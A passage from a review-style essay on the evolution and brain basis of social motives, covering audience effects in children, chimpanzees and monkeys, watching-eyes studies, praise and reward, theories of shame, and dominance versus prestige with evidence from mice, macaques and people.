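Engelmann and colleagues argue that the children cared what the watcher thought of them. The child who would lose the sticker was absent and anonymous, so the children being tested could expect no favour in return, and a six-year-old watcher is less likely to punish than an adult. Fear of being reported to an adult could still explain some of the drop in stealing, though it would not explain a rise in sharing.

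The result for chimpanzees is harder to interpret. The researchers expected almost all of them to steal food they could eat, so a chimpanzee that "stole" could not eat the food. The chimpanzees also had little reason to worry about what the male thought of them. In Riedl's trapdoor experiment, bystanders did not punish thieves, and a dominant male might not object to a subordinate losing her food. The male also had no later chance to choose or reject the chimpanzee he had watched, as a cleaner fish's customers do. An experiment that gave him that choice would be a fairer test.

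Even so, Engelmann and colleagues had predicted that chimpanzees might steal more in front of the male to look tough, and the chimpanzees did not do that either. The researchers suspect that chimpanzees lack both the motive and the ability to think about what others think of them.

### Newer work on chimpanzees and monkeys

Primates do respond to bystanders in other situations. Binning and colleagues note that low-ranking chimpanzees under attack exaggerate their screams if a chimpanzee that outranks the attacker is nearby and could step in. This is an audience effect, but the exaggeration probably serves to get immediate help, and it need not affect how anyone judges the victim later.

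Lin, Muramatsu and Yamamoto (2024), in *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees*, analysed six years of records from six chimpanzees at Kyoto University's primate institute. The chimpanzees touched numerals on a screen in ascending order while varying numbers of people watched. In the easiest task, the odds of success fell by 3% to 6% for each additional person. In the hardest, which required them to memorise the numerals' positions, performance improved slightly as the number of experimenters rose. People, by contrast, usually do better at easy tasks and worse at hard ones in front of others.

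Lin and colleagues had no unwatched sessions to compare because somebody always had to run the equipment. The chimpanzees might have been reacting to the mere presence of people, some of whom gave them extra food between sessions. The researchers draw no conclusion about reputation.

Monkeys may pay attention to who is watching a fight. In *Audience effects in sooty mangabey agonistic behavior*, Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2025) followed 33 adult sooty mangabeys, a ground-living monkey, in the forests of Ivory Coast and analysed 887 encounters, 359 of which involved aggression. The odds of aggression were about twice as high when a monkey that outranked the aggressor was nearby, and aggression was more common in front of larger audiences. The presence of friends made no detectable difference.

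The monkeys might be advertising how dangerous they are, which would be a reputation for toughness, not cooperation. But the researchers concede that a high-ranking neighbour might instead make a monkey anxious and quicker to attack. They also recorded who was nearby only every 15 minutes, so their records did not always match the audience during an encounter. To test for reputation, they would need to check whether high-ranking witnesses are later more tolerant of the aggressor.

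The chimpanzee and mangabey studies are therefore evidence of audience effects at most. Neither shows impression management.

### Do pictures of eyes make people behave better?

In 2006 Melissa Bateson and colleagues put pictures above the honesty box in a university tea room. People paid more for their drinks when the picture showed eyes than when it showed flowers. Some researchers concluded that humans evolved a mechanism that reacts to any sign of a watcher as if reputation were at stake, even when the person knows the picture cannot see. If so, this would help fill in the trigger entry of a specification, because a pair of eyes is a simple pattern that an innate detector in the brainstem could recognise.

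Later experiments have weakened the case that images of eyes make people more generous. The 2021 study *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* found that eyes made no difference to how much money people shared, and its 355 participants should have been enough to detect an effect of the size found earlier. People who knew that others would see their choice felt more observed but gave no more either, so the game may have been a poor test of reputation in general. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) found no effect of such cues on online giving to charity. A 2025 experiment, *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, still reports an effect, but only on giving to charity.

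Pictures of eyes may be better at preventing bad behaviour than at encouraging good behaviour. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* cites a meta-analysis that found they reliably reduce antisocial behaviour, and the children in Engelmann's study also showed a clearer change in stealing than in sharing. The effect does not seem to extend to other species. Dogs took food despite the eyes, and Lin and colleagues cite a similar test in which pictures of chimpanzees with prominent eyes had no overall effect on whether chimpanzees took food.

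### Praise and the reward system

People want approval as well as the practical benefits of a good reputation, and approval activates some of the same brain regions as other rewards. In 2008, Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned people as they won money and as they read flattering descriptions of themselves that they believed strangers had written. Both activated overlapping areas of the striatum. In a later experiment by the same group, people decided whether to donate to charity, sometimes believing that others were watching. Activity in the lower part of the striatum was high when they donated in front of others and when they kept the money unobserved.

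An overlap in a brain scan does not show that the same neurons respond, because each point in the image averages over a very large number of cells. It also does not show that the pleasure of praise is innate. Money activates the striatum too, and people learn to value money. Children might likewise learn to value praise because it tends to come with food, affection and safety. In Byrnes's account, activity in the striatum could reflect a reward signal that originates in the hypothalamus or brainstem, or one that the brain has learned to expect.

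Recording the source of that signal would require an animal that responds to something like praise, and dogs are an obvious candidate. For a 2016 study, Peter Cook, Gregory Berns and colleagues trained 15 dogs to lie still in a scanner. In 13 of them, part of the striatum responded at least as strongly to a cue for the owner's praise as to a cue for food. But people have bred dogs to attend to humans, and a dog's owner also feeds and strokes it.

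Mice allow much more precise measurements. Lisa Gunaydin, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues reported in 2014 that the dopamine pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens became more active when a mouse interacted with another mouse, and that stimulating this pathway increased social contact. But social contact is different from approval, because praise tells a person that someone has judged them favourably, while a mouse may enjoy contact with a companion that has made no judgement of it.

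A closer counterpart would be friendly attention that depends on what the animal has just done, such as grooming that a macaque receives only after a groupmate has watched it share food. Researchers could compare the dopamine response to that grooming with the response to the same grooming given whether or not the macaque had shared. A larger response would still not be enough evidence if the macaque had learned that grooming leads to food or protection. A cleaner fish also benefits when a client that has watched it work invites an inspection, but the benefit is a meal.

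## Shame and its possible origin in submission

Shame is the pain people feel when they believe that others think less of them, or would if some fact about them became known. Ashamed people typically lower their head and eyes, let their shoulders drop, speak little and want to get away.

Shame is easy to confuse with guilt, embarrassment and fear of a superior. Guilt concerns harm to someone else, and a person can feel it even if the victim never finds out. *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of infidelity. Someone who felt both guilt and shame might refrain, while someone who felt only shame might cheat and hide it. Embarrassment is usually milder and briefer than shame. It tends to follow a breach of manners, such as spilling a drink, and often comes with a nervous smile.

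Fear of a superior concerns what that individual might do. A low-ranking macaque can fear a dominant one without any idea of what the dominant thinks of it, whereas people can feel ashamed in front of an audience that poses no danger. *The evolution of shame and its display* (Landers and Sznycer, 2022) describes an experiment in which teenage girls earned more money the longer they sang. Girls who thought they sang badly stopped sooner when told that the audience were excellent singers than when told that the audience were poor ones. The excellent singers were no more likely to hurt them, but their low opinion seems to have mattered more.

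### From appeasement to shame

When a low-ranking primate meets a high-ranking one, it often looks away and lowers its head and body, which makes an attack less likely. Biologists call this an appeasement display. The psychologists Paul Gilbert and Dacher Keltner and the anthropologist Daniel Fessler, among others, think human shame grew out of it. In their view, human ancestors inherited both the display and the feeling behind it, and as people came to depend on shared rules, they also began to feel it when they failed to meet a standard, even with no superior present. In *Shame, Status, and Social Roles*, Gilbert and McGuire (1998) argue that the brain and body mechanisms behind shame evolved from older ones that regulated rank, especially submission.

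Fessler's evidence comes partly from fieldwork in Bengkulu, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. People there use the word *malu* both for what they feel after breaking a rule and for what they feel around someone important when they have done nothing wrong. Fessler treats the second use as a remnant of the older feeling. Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (2018), who questioned whether "shame" means the same as its Spanish and Malayalam translations, note that Fessler found Californians' accounts of shame resembled guilt, unlike those from Bengkulu.

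There is good evidence that subordinate animals have a submissive display and that ashamed people adopt a similar posture. *Through a Glass, Darwinian* describes lowered heads and averted eyes in subordinates of many species, and Landers and Sznycer list comparable behaviour in chimpanzees, macaques, lemurs, rats, mice and hamsters. Homology between the human and animal displays is an inference, and Landers and Sznycer leave both possibilities open by writing "homologues or analogues". Their list also includes fish, lizards and stone crabs. The crab's line split from the vertebrates more than 500 million years ago, and its display very probably evolved separately. Crouching is the opposite of a threatening posture and an obvious way to look harmless, so resemblance between two species is weak evidence of homology by itself.

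The case is stronger within the primates. Macaques and chimpanzees both lower themselves before dominants, so the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor with humans did so too. But this inference covers only the posture. No comparison of living species shows that a feeling first prompted by superiors came to be prompted by falling short of shared standards. The best support for that step is Fessler's example of one word used for both situations. Shame could instead be a new human reaction that took over an old posture, much as the neuron C2 in sea slugs acquired a role in swimming.

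### Does the posture appease people?

If shame derives from appeasement, an ashamed posture should calm people who know about an offence. Most of the experiments that Landers and Sznycer review found that it does. Observers felt more sympathy for students who looked ashamed after failing a presentation than for those who looked embarrassed. Observers also judged a convicted criminal less guilty, and gave him a shorter sentence, if he showed shame or embarrassment than if his face was neutral. In another experiment, people were more lenient towards fictitious sex offenders who expressed shame than towards those who expressed sadness or remorse.

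Nobody in these experiments could have attacked, and some of the offenders were fictional, so the results are better evidence of leniency than of a threat ending. The effect also depends on who is watching. *Put your Hands up in the Air*, a series of sport studies, reports that displays of pride and shame affect opponents and teammates differently, and advises athletes not to show shame at all.

Landers and Sznycer suggest that the shame posture may also help people escape notice. People find a face faster and remember it better when it looks straight at them, so looking away might make a culprit harder to identify. When Landers and Sznycer wrote, nobody had tested whether the shame posture has this effect. Hiding this way seems less likely to work in a small community, where people recognise one another by height, build and clothes, and Landers and Sznycer accept that the idea has to pass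 a test with familiar people. If hiding were the main function, the link with submission would be weaker, because an appeasement display works only if the dominant animal notices it.

### Blind and sighted athletes

People might learn to look ashamed by watching others, but people blind from birth cannot learn it this way. Tracy and Matsumoto therefore compared how sighted, blind and congenitally blind athletes reacted to winning and losing (*The spontaneous expression of pride and shame*, 2008). The athletes were judo competitors from more than 30 countries at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games (Medical Xpress, *Study of Olympic athletes shows that pride and shame are universal*, 2008).

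Athletes who lost showed behaviour associated with shame in most cultures. The reaction was weaker in sighted athletes from highly individualistic countries, mainly in North America and western Eurasia, but congenitally blind athletes showed it across cultures. Tracy and Matsumoto concluded that the display is probably innate and that some sighted people suppress it because their culture discourages it. This explanation fits the pattern well, since blind athletes from the same countries would have had less opportunity to learn when to hide it.

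The study recorded athletes' posture, which after a loss may reflect sadness or exhaustion instead of shame. *Pride*, a textbook chapter, shows that sighted athletes' strongest reactions to losing were a narrowed chest and slumped shoulders. Neither is as distinctive as a lowered gaze. Blind people can also learn about posture through touch or from parents who tell them to stand up straight, although that would not easily explain why they slump after losing.

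Judo is also a limited test of Fessler's account because a player who loses has just been overpowered by an opponent, much like a macaque that submits. The slump could therefore be inherited directly from submission without showing anything about shame over a lie or a broken promise. To connect submission to that kind of shame, researchers would need to see the same posture in congenitally blind people who had been caught breaking a rule.

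### Shame as a forecast of other people's opinions

Sznycer and colleagues instead ask what shame is for. Early humans relied on others for food when ill and for help when attacked, so anyone who seemed less worth helping was in danger. On the "information threat theory", shame evolved to limit that danger. It deters people from acts that would lower them too far in others' esteem, makes them conceal damaging facts, and reduces the harm once those facts are out.

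The deterrent part amounts to a calculation. Let *B* be the direct benefit of an act, *D* the cost of the lower opinion others would then have of the person, and *p* the chance that they find out. The act pays on average if

*B* > *p* × *D*,

so shame works best as a deterrent if its strength is equal to *p* × *D*. Suppose stealing something brings a benefit of 3, the loss of esteem would cost 10, and the chance of discovery is one half. The expected cost is 5, and a thief whose shame amounted to only 2 would go ahead and lose 2 on average. If the chance of discovery were one tenth, the expected cost would be 1, and a person whose shame still amounted to 5 would give up an average gain of 2.

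This theory covers more cases of shame than Fessler's. People can lose esteem by breaking a rule, but they may also lose it through illness, weakness or poverty, so the theory predicts shame about those too. That could explain why victims of torture and rape often report shame although they did nothing wrong. The theory also conflicts with "attributional" theories, in which shame comes from blaming one's own character for a failure. Sznycer (2019) objects that attributional theories treat shame as a pathological version of guilt, when the two seem to be separate adaptations with different functions.

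To test whether shame follows *D*, Sznycer and colleagues wrote 29 short scenarios, such as having poor table manners, being ungenerous or taking bad care of one's children. One group of participants rated how negatively they would view someone of their own age and sex in each scenario. A separate group rated how much shame they would feel in it themselves. The researchers then correlated the two groups' average ratings across the scenarios.

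In *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with 12 scenarios in 15 small-scale communities. These included Shuar forager-farmers in the Ecuadorian Amazon, Tuvan herders in Russia and the Ik of Uganda.

| Sample | People | Correlation between shame and local disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first study | 118 | 0.69 |
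| India, first study | 155 | 0.79 |
| Israel (university sample) | 165 | 0.67 |
| United States, second study | 200 | 0.79 |
| India, second study | 151 | 0.82 |
| 15 small-scale communities | 899 | 0.84 on average (0.69–0.94) |

In the second study in the United States and India, the researchers also asked other participants how sad or anxious they would feel. Disapproval correlated much less with sadness (0.23 and 0.36) than with shame, and somewhat less with anxiety (0.37 and 0.57). Once the researchers controlled for shame, neither sadness nor anxiety was clearly linked to disapproval. In each small-scale community, shame also correlated with disapproval in the other 14 (0.69 on average). Distance, language and religion did not explain how closely any two communities agreed.

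### Objections to the ratings

The participants only imagined the situations they rated, which is an obvious objection. Sznycer and colleagues reply that the theory is about imagined shame, because a deterrent has to work before the act. This is a fair answer for the deterrent part of the theory, but it leaves the rest untested. Participants could also have rated the scenarios without feeling anything. Anyone who knows the word "shame" knows that it goes with disgrace, and could rate theft high and bad table manners low from that knowledge alone. The comparison with sadness does not rule this out, since people also know that theft is not especially sad.

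The researchers left guilt and embarrassment out of the comparison because participants might treat them as synonyms of shame. The results therefore cannot show that disapproval is tied more closely to shame than to guilt, the most important distinction for the theory. The 2018 team also acknowledged that its measure of disapproval does not measure lost esteem, because nobody rated the imagined person beforehand. The questions did not vary the chance of discovery, so they tested *D* but not *p*.

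Averaging across people hides individual differences, and using scenarios that differ widely in disgracefulness makes a high correlation easier to get. The second problem now looks minor, because *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, a 2023 follow-up in the United States and India, grouped scenarios of similar disgracefulness and still found strong correlations within each group.

Countries agree partly because the researchers chose scenarios that they expected to matter everywhere. When Sznycer and colleagues used scenarios on which Indians and Americans disagreed, shame in one country no longer followed disapproval in the other. The theory requires this result, but we would also expect it if children had a general dislike of disapproval and learned what their neighbours dislike. The correlations therefore do not show whether shame is an innate drive that takes its content from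 local opinion. They also do not show whether shame began as submission, and Sznycer and colleagues say that their studies are poorly suited to choosing between evolutionary theories.

### What an animal experiment could measure

Researchers can measure submission in an animal by filming its posture, testing its stress hormones and recording how it behaves after a defeat. Mice that have repeatedly lost fights often avoid other mice, a reaction that laboratories use to test drugs. Shame also involves the judgement "they think less of me", which may have no equivalent in an animal.

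Experimenters can tell a person, but not a mouse, that someone is judging them. This lets human experiments separate the effect of being judged from the effect of having someone else present. In a 2008 experiment by Sally Dickerson and colleagues, people's cortisol levels rose when an audience evaluated their performance, but not when another person was just present.

An animal can, however, see who watched it lose. Logan Grosenick and colleagues reported in 2007 that male cichlid fish work out their rivals' ranks by watching them fight one another, so a bystander may treat a fish differently after seeing it lose. Researchers could let an animal lose a fight in front of one stranger while a screen blocked another's view, then introduce it to each stranger separately. If it crouched more in front of the stranger that had seen the fight, it would be keeping track of who knew about the defeat.

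The strangers would have to stay still or behind glass, because one that had seen the defeat might act more boldly and provoke the crouch. Even a clear result would not show impression management, since the loser might only expect an attack from any animal that had seen it beaten. People still feel shame when the witness is harmless, but it is hard to see how an experiment could convince a mouse that a witness is harmless.

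### The brain basis of shame

Researchers know little about how the human brain produces shame. Coralie Bastin and colleagues reviewed the scanning studies in 2016 and found that the anterior insula was active in shame, embarrassment and guilt, and that shame also involved parts of the frontal cortex. Participants in such studies usually recall or imagine an episode while lying still, so the scans have the same weakness as the scenario ratings and cannot capture the posture of shame.

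The evidence from below the cortex is mostly indirect. Neurons in the hypothalamus start the chain of signals that releases cortisol, so the hypothalamus must take part in the response that Dickerson measured. But the same neurons respond to pain, cold and loss of blood, so we can learn something about the output of shame from a rise in cortisol, but almost nothing about its trigger.

In mice, researchers have located some of the neurons involved in fear of a dominant animal. Cornelius Gross's laboratory reported in 2013 that separate groups of neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus are essential for fear of predators and fear of aggressive mice. If shame is an extension of submission, the human counterparts of the second group are a natural place to look for its neural basis. Activity there during shame would be much better evidence of homology than a similar posture, but nobody has reported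 recording it in people.

Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit could produce something like shame without any submission circuit. When a respected friend looks displeased, *F* is positive, *P* is negative and *A* is large, so the result is unpleasant. It would be just as unpleasant if the friend had a toothache, so a person would have to learn to tell when the displeasure is directed at them. The formula also produces only a reward or a penalty. If the slump of the blind judo players is innate, a specification of shame also needs a motor command that lowers the head and shoulders. Such a command is easiest to study in the crouch of a mouse facing a dominant mouse.

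## Dominance and prestige as two routes to status

A mouse that crouches in front of a stronger mouse is probably trying to avoid an attack. People defer out of fear too, but they also defer to people who pose no threat, as when club players go quiet to hear a retired champion explain a move. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argued that these are two kinds of status. People gain dominance by force or the threat of force, and they gain prestige when others freely grant them rank out of esteem or a wish to learn from them.

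In their account, prestige began with copying. Natural selection favoured people who could tell which of their neighbours were most successful and copy them. But learning a difficult skill, such as making a bow, takes a long time at an expert's side, and the expert has little reason to allow it. People therefore evolved a readiness to flatter experts and do them favours in return for access. Newcomers who cannot yet judge skill can start with whoever receives the most deference.

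Dominance and prestige should look different in practice. The table combines signs of each from *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) and a later review by Cheng, *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*.

| Lower-ranking person's reaction | To a dominant person | To a prestigious person |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Fear | Admiration |
| Distance | Keeps away | Seeks contact |
| Gaze | Looks away if the other might notice | Watches closely |
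| Response to influence | Complies to escape harm | Copies, and often adopts the person's opinions |

### Feared experts and generous bullies

Some people seem to have both kinds of status. Trainees may study how a brilliant but cruel surgeon operates and still avoid her in the corridor. This is consistent with the distinction because Cheng and colleagues treat dominance and prestige as features of a relationship, so one person can have both. The trainees imitate her because of her prestige and avoid her because of her dominance. Their obedience could come from either, and one way to find out is to see whether it lasts once she no longer controls their careers.

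Force can also be useful to followers. According to *Rebels with a cause*, people are usually reluctant to give influence to domineering people, but become more willing during economic uncertainty or conflict with another group. *Dominance meets competence* (2026) offers an explanation: groups grant leadership to people with the skills the situation demands, which may include stopping fights, defending resources and dealing with outside threats. A war leader could therefore be feared by enemies and freely admired by their own group. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in humans*, add that observers may mistake a dominant person's bearing for a sign of merit.

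A bully who shares his takings is harder to classify. His supporters stay close willingly, but they gain food or protection and may learn nothing from him. If prestige is deference given in return for information, as Henrich and Gil-White proposed, he has none. Later definitions are broader. Cheng and colleagues include deference to an attractive coalition partner, and *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) links prestige to the ability to benefit others in general. By these definitions, the bully has prestige among his supporters and dominance over everyone else. The choice of definition matters for other species because an animal can supply food or support without teaching anything.

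Prestige can also make generosity pay. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, modelled how it could spread cooperation and favour generous leaders. A simplified example shows the logic. Suppose a group of *N* people has a common pot, and each unit that someone pays in becomes *r* units, which the group shares equally. A person who pays in alone gets back *r*/*N*, which is a loss if *r* is smaller than *N*. If *k* followers copy a leader who pays in, the leader gets back (1 + *k*) × *r*/*N* and comes out ahead when

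*k* > *N*/*r* − 1.

In a group of 10 with *r* = 3, a leader needs only three such followers.

### Evidence for both routes in people

Cheng and colleagues put 191 students at a Canadian university into 36 same-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and members rated one another afterwards.

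The researchers also measured influence directly. If a student gave item *k* the rank *x*ₖ and the group gave it the rank *g*ₖ, the student's score was

−Σ |*x*ₖ − *g*ₖ|,

added up over all 15 items. The students whose private lists were closest to the group's final list had the highest scores. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the groupmates' ratings of dominance and prestige.

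| Measure | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as groupmates rated it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as two observers rated it from video | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Influence on the group's list | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking, as groupmates rated it | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Liking, as two observers rated it from video | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Both were associated with influence, but only prestige was associated with being liked. This is good evidence for two separate routes, but weaker evidence that one of them works through threat. The average dominance rating was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and strangers who meet for 20 minutes have little to fear from one another, so the "dominant" students may just have been pushy. The direct measure of influence is also flawed, since a student whose list already resembled everyone else's would score well without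 persuading anyone.

In a second experiment, 59 other students wore eye-trackers while watching two minutes of video of three group members. They looked at a person for about two seconds longer for each extra point on either the dominance or the prestige scale. Because the viewers could safely stare at a dominant person on a screen, the experiment could not test whether people look away from dominant individuals in person.

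Studies in other countries give dominance a smaller role. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (Durkee and colleagues, 2020) compared people's judgments of which personal characteristics help or harm others with how those characteristics affect status in 14 countries. Characteristics that benefit others raised status, while the power to inflict harm did little for it. This does not necessarily contradict the moon experiment, because a person can influence others without having their respect.

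In a preprint, Redhead and colleagues tested the consequences of both kinds of status in four rural Colombian communities. They asked 496 people to name the neighbours they considered prestigious, dominant, trustworthy or frightening. The participants then played games in which they could give money to particular neighbours, take it from them, or pay to reduce what they had. Players knew whom their decisions affected, but the neighbours did not know who had made the decisions.

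Prestigious people had more friends, received more gifts and lost less to neighbours who took from them or punished them. Dominant people also had more friends and received more gifts, but their neighbours feared and distrusted them more, and took from them and punished them more often. The researchers conclude that dominance is a precarious strategy, although some people seem to benefit from staying close to a dominant neighbour. The punishment finding rests on few decisions, because players paid to reduce a neighbour's money in fewer than 1% of possible cases.

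If prestige evolved to help people find good teachers, prestigious people should know more than others. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of hierarchy in existing groups, but neither kind was related to members' knowledge of the task. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*. They recruited 800 people online in groups of ten to judge whether a screen showed more blue or yellow dots. After 10 trials alone, participants had to choose a group member to copy on each of 40 further trials. They could see how accurate each member had been over the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 trials and how often others had copied that member, which was the measure of prestige.

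The influence of a member's prestige grew with the number of times others had copied that member, raised to the power 2.76, so a member copied twice as often as another had nearly seven times as much of this influence. Participants gave prestige more than three times as much weight as accuracy when they saw accuracy for only one trial, but less than half as much when they saw ten trials. Prestige clearly tracked skill in every condition except the single-trial one, so a group with poor information may end up following the wrong people.

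Morgan and colleagues also simulated a population in which sensitivity to prestige could evolve, and the sensitivity settled at a power of about 3. They take the close match as a sign that the sensitivity is an evolved adaptation, but people might reach a similar value by learning from experience how much to trust popularity. The simulation wrongly predicted that people would always give prestige more weight than accuracy. It also left out dominance and the customs that groups use to limit prestige, such as the Ju/'hoansi habit of belittling the meat a successful hunter brings home.

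### Rank in mice

No test in mice measures anything like prestige, but researchers can easily measure rank through contests. In the tube test, which dates from 1961, two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and each tries to make the other back out. Researchers test every pair in a cage and rank the mice by their wins. *Eliminating the VGlut2-Dependent Glutamatergic Transmission of Parvalbumin-Expressing Neurons* reports that mice kept the same position from one day to the next in 87% of cases, against 59% in an earlier study.

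In 2011, Fei Wang, Hailan Hu and colleagues compared the brains of high- and low-ranking mice that shared a cage. Dominant mice had stronger excitatory connections onto the main output neurons of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The researchers then used viruses to change the strength of those connections. Subordinates rose in rank when the connections became stronger, and dominant mice fell when they became weaker, so the connections help determine rank.

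In 2017, Tingting Zhou, Hu and colleagues found that some neurons in the same area fired faster when a mouse pushed or held its ground in a contest, but not when it retreated. Activating the area made mice win immediately. The team also stimulated the pathway to this area from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* describes how high-frequency stimulation, which strengthens the connection, raised a mouse's rank, and low-frequency stimulation, which weakens the connection, lowered its rank. Winning in the tube also helped mice win a different contest, over a warm spot in a cold cage.

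In 2022 Nancy Padilla-Coreano, Kay Tye and colleagues had pairs of mice compete for food rewards. The combined activity of neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted a mouse's rank and its success in the contest. Stimulating the neurons that send signals from there to the lateral hypothalamus made mice more dominant. In Byrnes's terms, this pathway runs from the Learning Subsystem to the Steering Subsystem, so it might let past wins and losses adjust an innate competitive drive, though the experiment did not test this.

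More activity in the frontal cortex does not always mean higher rank. In *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied contests between unfamiliar males and traced a pathway from the mediodorsal thalamus to the rear of the anterior cingulate cortex, next to the area Wang studied. According to *Atypical social behaviors in mouse models for Rett syndrome*, this thalamic input inhibits the output neurons of higher-ranking mice.

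These circuits may also have more to do with competing than with knowing one's rank. *Postsynaptic lncRNA Sera/Pkm2 pathway orchestrates the transition from social competition to rank* describes recordings from 379 prefrontal neurons in ten mice that competed for food. About 26% of the neurons responded differently to winning and losing, but only 8% responded differently to higher- and lower-ranking rivals. A stubborn mouse can win the tube test without frightening its rival, so the test captures only part of dominance.

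### Rank in macaques and people

In 2014 MaryAnn Noonan and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 macaques that lived in groups. Rank correlated with the amount of grey matter in the amygdala, the hypothalamus, part of the brainstem, and areas of the temporal and prefrontal cortex. Grey matter in the cortical areas, but not the deeper ones, also varied with group size. Scans like these cannot show whether the brain differences caused high rank or resulted from it.

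Researchers studying people usually create a rank order in the laboratory. Caroline Zink and colleagues reported in 2008 that seeing a higher-ranked player activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. When ranks could change during the game, the amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex also responded. In 2016, Romain Ligneul and colleagues had people compete against opponents of different skill and found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked each opponent's standing. Weak electrical stimulation over that area made people give more weight to victories than to defeats when they judged their standing.

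| Part of the system | Evidence in mice | Evidence in macaques or people | Likely correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Changing its connections changes rank | Activity tracks opponents' standing, and stimulation alters learning from wins | Plausible for learning from contests, although researchers dispute which mouse and human areas match |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | Stimulating its pathway to the cortex changes rank | Little evidence on rank | Both species have the pathway, but its role in human rank is unknown |
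| Amygdala and hypothalamus | Some cell groups set off or suppress attacks | Grey matter varies with rank in macaques | The regions are homologous, but scans cannot identify the cells |
| Vomeronasal organ, which detects scents from other animals | Its neurons influence who wins a first contest, as Pallé, Montero and colleagues (2020), in *Gαi2+ vomeronasal neurons govern the initial outcome of an acute social competition*, found | Adult humans appear to have no working version | None |

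The human experiments do not fit neatly under dominance or prestige. Participants were ranked by their performance in a game, and they had little reason to fear better players or want to learn from them. Comparing the mouse results with human dominance would require studying people who are afraid of a rival, which researchers can rarely arrange in a scanner.

### Precursors of prestige in other animals

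According to *By Reverence, Not Fear*, evidence for prestige outside humans is "virtually non-existent". But chimpanzees are selective about whom they copy. In 2010 Victoria Horner, de Waal and colleagues let two captive groups watch two trained chimpanzees solve the same food task in different ways. The methods were equally difficult and earned equal rewards, but observers preferred the one used by the older, higher-ranking animal that had succeeded at earlier tasks. Only two chimpanzees were preferred as models, so the researchers could not separate the effects of age, rank and past success.

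In 2015, Rachel Kendal and colleagues partly separated the effects of rank and skill. They gave four chimpanzee groups a new foraging device and found separate biases towards copying high-ranking individuals and skilled ones. The bias towards skill is the more likely precursor of prestige, because chimpanzees might watch a dominant animal only because it is dangerous or gets to the device first. Neither study showed that the observers deferred to the animals they copied, as prestige would require.

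Bernard Chapais argued in 2015 that competence already earns favours among primates, so human prestige could have developed from existing behaviour. A 2009 experiment by Cécile Fruteau and colleagues supports his argument. They set up a container that let one low-ranking female vervet monkey provide food for her whole group, and her companions began to groom her more. When a second female could also provide food, the first received less grooming. The monkeys were freely giving favours to an individual that could not force them to, which meets the broad definition of prestige.

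The vervet case does not meet Henrich and Gil-White's definition of prestige, because the vervets gained food, not information. A defender of their theory can reply that deferring to others in order to learn from them is worthwhile only when there is a lot to learn. Humans have cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to the skills of the last, so an expert may know things that a beginner could never work out alone. A chimpanzee can learn most of what it needs by watching its mother, or by watching others from a distance, so it has little reason to defer to them for a closer view.

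The reply explains why prestige would be rare in other animals, but it doesn't show that they lack the motives for it. Researchers could test for those motives by teaching one low-ranking monkey to open a box that feeds only the monkey that opens it. If others groomed that monkey in order to sit close and watch, and stopped once they had learned the trick, they would be trading grooming for information. The skilled monkey would have to eat all the food at once, to rule out grooming for scraps.

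### New drive, old drive or learned strategy

A new drive would make people enjoy being near admired people and copying them, even if they had never learned that this was useful. Experiments with young children offer some support. According to *By Reverence, Not Fear*, children were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders were watching as one whom bystanders ignored. Margoni et al. (2026) note that evolutionary accounts predict an early preference for learning from prestigious people over dominant ones. But even young children have had years to learn that the people others watch tend to be worth watching, so these experiments cannot rule out learning.

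Learning clearly plays some part. Morgan's participants relied less on prestige when they had better information about skill, and the skills that earn prestige differ between societies. But a purely learned strategy would still need a goal, and anyone proposing one would have to explain why the admired person enjoys admiration. *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* cites evidence that the brain processes gains in status much as it processes money. As with praise, this does not show that the pleasure is innate.

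On present evidence, people most likely seek out those with prestige because of an old drive with a new trigger. Macaques already pay attention to high-ranking individuals, and vervets already seek out and groom useful ones. Once human ancestors had skills that took years to learn, knowledge could become another reason to value a companion, and experience could teach people whom to approach. This explanation assumes fewer new adaptations than a separate drive would, but no one has shown that the same neurons are involved when a vervet grooms a provider and when a person seeks out an expert.

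The trigger for copying might be simpler than a judgement of skill, such as other animals' attention. Several faces turned towards one individual are easy to see, and macaques can follow one another's gaze. To test this, researchers could show macaques two equally skilled monkeys of the same rank, with others watching only one of them, and see which one the macaques copy.

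## Norm psychology as inherited instinct or learned skill

Norms are a community's mostly unwritten rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden. They cover theft, promises and even how close to stand to someone in conversation. They shape when people feel cheated, whom they punish and what makes them ashamed. Every known society has norms, but their content varies so much that people must learn it. Researchers disagree about whether people inherit a mental system for learning and enforcing norms or learn that ability too.

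### Group patterns and the minds behind them

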